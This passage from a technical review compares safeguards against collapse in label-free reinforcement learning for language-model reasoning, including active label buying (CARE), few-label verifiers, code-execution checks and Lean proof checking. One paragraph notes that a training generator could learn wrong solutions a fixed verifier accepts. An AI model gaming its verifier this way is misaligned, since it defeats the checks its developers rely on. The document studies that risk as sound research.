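Classical active learning asks a person to label the examples that would help most, often those the classifier is least sure about. Wang, Lu and colleagues argue that uncertainty is the wrong guide here. They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the update. If A holds the advantages under the gold label and Ã those under the vote, the corrective advantage gap is the length of A − Ã. For eight rollouts and a wrong majority, it works out as follows:

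| Majority (wrong) | Correct | Other wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5, all different | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the vote's update is the exact opposite of the gold label's. A gold label is less valuable when every rollout is wrong, because it can't provide a better response for the model to learn from. Selecting by entropy would prioritize the scattered answers in the third row over the confident mistake in the first.

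Wang, Lu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how well the two updates for one question can align. The limit falls as the gap grows. For eight rollouts, if the responses' gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine between the updates is exactly 1 − gap²/16, which is −1 for the top row. Without those conditions on the gradients, the limit can be much looser.

The gap depends on the gold answer, so nobody can compute it before buying the label. Their method, CARE, predicts it with two small classifiers:

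1. One classifier estimates whether each majority answer is right, from the model's internal representations, the lengths of the responses and the sizes of the answer groups.
2. The questions with the most reliable majorities, 10% or 25% of the batch depending on the model, keep their majority labels. CARE multiplies their advantages by the estimated reliability.
3. For the remaining questions, another classifier predicts how many rollouts outside the majority are correct, and from this the expected gap.
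4. CARE buys labels for the 20% of the batch with the largest expected gaps and drops everything else.
5. The bought labels also train both classifiers for the next step.

The researchers compared CARE with other ways to spend the same budget, about 3,500 labels per pass through the data. The aim in this comparison is the best checkpoint of each run, so the scores don't show the later collapse. These are average accuracies in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks:

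| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, with 20% gold labels at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Votes, with 20% gold labels by highest entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| Votes, with 20% gold labels by largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Gold labels for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

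Replacing a random fifth of the votes with gold labels had almost no effect, and those runs still collapsed. In classical self-training, true labels in the objective are supposed to keep the model from drifting, but here they couldn't outweigh the wrong votes on the other questions. Training only on the gold labels worked better than combining them with all the votes.

CARE outperformed selection by the true gap, even though it can only estimate that gap, probably because it discards more than half of the questions while the other methods train on all remaining votes. Removing the reliable majority labels made CARE worse, so some pseudo-labels are worth keeping. With a budget of 40%, the smallest model performed as well as it did when trained with gold labels for every question.

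Obtaining some labels therefore works as a safeguard in reinforcement learning too, but only with a filter that discards doubtful votes. None of the tests used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and a 20% label budget is large for anyone who chose label-free training to avoid labeling.

### Two hundred labels and a verifier

A cheaper idea is to spend the labels on a judge. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* starts from the view that checking a solution is easier than producing one, so a few labels can train a useful verifier. The experiment used 200 mathematics problems with known answers and a model of only 0.5 billion parameters. One copy learned to classify solutions as right or wrong. It then judged solutions to 100,000 unlabelled problems, and the researchers kept the 2,911 it was surest were correct. Fine-tuning on these and the 200 labelled problems gave the following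 accuracy on 500 test problems:

| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2 |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6 |
| 200 labelled problems and 2,911 filtered solutions | 30.1 |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 30.6 |

The result is promising but less certain than it looks. With 500 test problems, each score has a margin of error of about four points either way. The researchers also used another 500 labelled problems to decide when to stop, so training used 700 labels in total.

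In this experiment, the verifier stays fixed while the generator trains once on the verifier's choices. In reinforcement learning, the generator would keep changing and could learn to produce wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, a risk the experiment doesn't test. CARE's classifiers avoid this problem by learning from new gold labels at every step. CoVerRL's verifier also keeps learning, but from the votes. A verifier trained once on a few hundred labels is still untested in reinforcement learning.

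### Checks by running code

Code can supply the independent view that co-training requires, if its errors differ from the model's. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds a code check to TTRL. A small coding model turns the calculations in each rollout into a Python program and runs it. If the output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout counts for five votes instead of one. For example, if four rollouts answer 8 and two give the correct answer, 12, then 12 wins by ten votes to four when only the two correct rollouts pass the check. But if two of the wrong rollouts also pass, 8 wins by twelve to ten.

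That can easily happen, because the program starts from the rollout's own calculation. If the rollout misses the square factor, a program that multiplies (1 + 1)(1 + 1)(1 + 1) will confirm the answer 8. Only a program that counts the divisors of the number in the question would expose the mistake. The check is therefore better at catching arithmetic slips than at catching misconceptions.

Even so, the method beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, from 15.8% to 20.8%. About half of that gain remained when the coding model judged the rollouts without running any code, so execution accounts for only about half.

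The verifier was weak. It judged about 73% of rollouts correctly, and fewer than 40% of the rollouts it approved were correct. Giving approved rollouts extra votes worked better than discarding all the rejected ones, presumably because extra votes limit the effect of each verifier mistake.

The check is much more powerful if the program can solve the question directly. Liao and colleagues also used puzzles about two people who each always lie or always tell the truth. Suppose A says "B is a liar" and B says "A and I are different". The verifier translates both statements into logical constraints, and the Z3 solver finds that A lies and B tells the truth. The untrained model solved 52.1% of these puzzles, compared with 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% after training with the solver's checks.

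### Checks by proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof checker to decide whether to reward the majority answer. For each question, another system translates that answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. If the proof succeeds, rollouts with the majority answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Because only the majority answer is checked, each question needs only one proof attempt.

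A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the answer may be wrong or the translation or proof search may have failed. When a proof fails, JURY-RL gives the majority a very small penalty and ranks the other rollouts by how many of the remaining ones share their answer. In the group with four answers of 8, two of 12, and one each of 10 and 11, the advantages are about −0.04 for 8, +1.46 for 12 and −1.37 for 10 and 11. The method therefore promotes the runner-up, 12, which is correct here. If the majority had been right and only the proof had failed, the method would have promoted a wrong answer.

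Chen, Fu and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on nine benchmarks in mathematics, code and general tasks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for different rewards after a failed proof:

| Reward after a failed proof | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Majority vote without proofs) | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| 1 for the majority answer | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
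| 0 for every rollout | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Runner-up promoted (JURY-RL) | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| (Gold labels) | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

JURY-RL matched gold-label training, and in mathematics it solved more problems when the models had several attempts. But the table's result for rewarding the majority answer after a failed proof is odd. As Chen, Fu and colleagues define the reward, the majority answer gets 1 whether or not the proof succeeds. That is the same as plain majority voting, yet the scores are up to seven points lower. They attribute the drop to reinforcing unproved answers, but plain voting reinforces those too. Chance differences in when a run collapses, or an undescribed difference in the set-up, seem more likely explanations. Gaps of one or two points elsewhere in the table therefore deserve caution.

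Lean rejects invalid proofs, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original question. Of the answers that passed the whole process, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% of those accepted by a language model judge. The proof process also rejected 12% of the right answers, while the judge rejected 4%. Proof checks carry over to reinforcement learning where questions can be translated faithfully into formal statements, and most of the remaining errors come from the translation.

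### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Reason in the older theory | Main evidence in reinforcement learning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Most errors lie near class boundaries | Labels that passed R-Zero's filter fell from 79% to 63% right | Only delays failure |
| Balance constraint | A constant answer passes any agreement test | In Ding's small network, answers stayed balanced but accuracy fell to chance | Untested on language models |
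| Novelty reward | Serves the same purpose for open answers | Pass@16 up 11.8 points on TTRL (Zhou and colleagues), but a tie on average accuracy in another comparison | Carries over for variety; untested against collapse in long runs |
| Soft labels | Many small steps extract information with little noise | Vote-share rewards did badly but aren't true soft labels | Untested |
| Small updates | Same as for soft labels | Many updates per batch brought collapse within 20 steps | Only delays failure |
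| Slow labeller | New errors take longer to reach the labels | Stable runs for Co-rewarding's slow teacher | Only delays failure |
| Frozen labels | Fixed labels contradict a constant answer | Stable training, but 63% of the gold update against 98% for fresh labels | Carries over, but wrong labels stay wrong |
| Early stopping without labels | Networks memorise wrong labels late | The reward keeps rising through collapse | Unreliable |
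| Labelled monitoring | Held-out accuracy reveals the peak | DiagEvo's best round chosen with 600 labels | Carries over |
| Buying labels | Some examples teach more than others | 37.1% with a 20% budget, 32.0% with votes, 41.1% with all labels (Wang, Lu and colleagues) | Carries over if doubtful votes are dropped |
| Few labels and a verifier | Judging is easier than solving | 30.1% with 200 training labels, 30.6% with 3,000, in one round of fine-tuning | Untested in the loop |
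| Running code | A second view with different errors | Better than TTRL in 15 of 15 comparisons (Liao and colleagues) | Carries over, but can miss misconceptions |
| Proof checking | A second view with different errors | Level with gold labels on three models (Chen, Fu and colleagues) | Carries over where translation is faithful |
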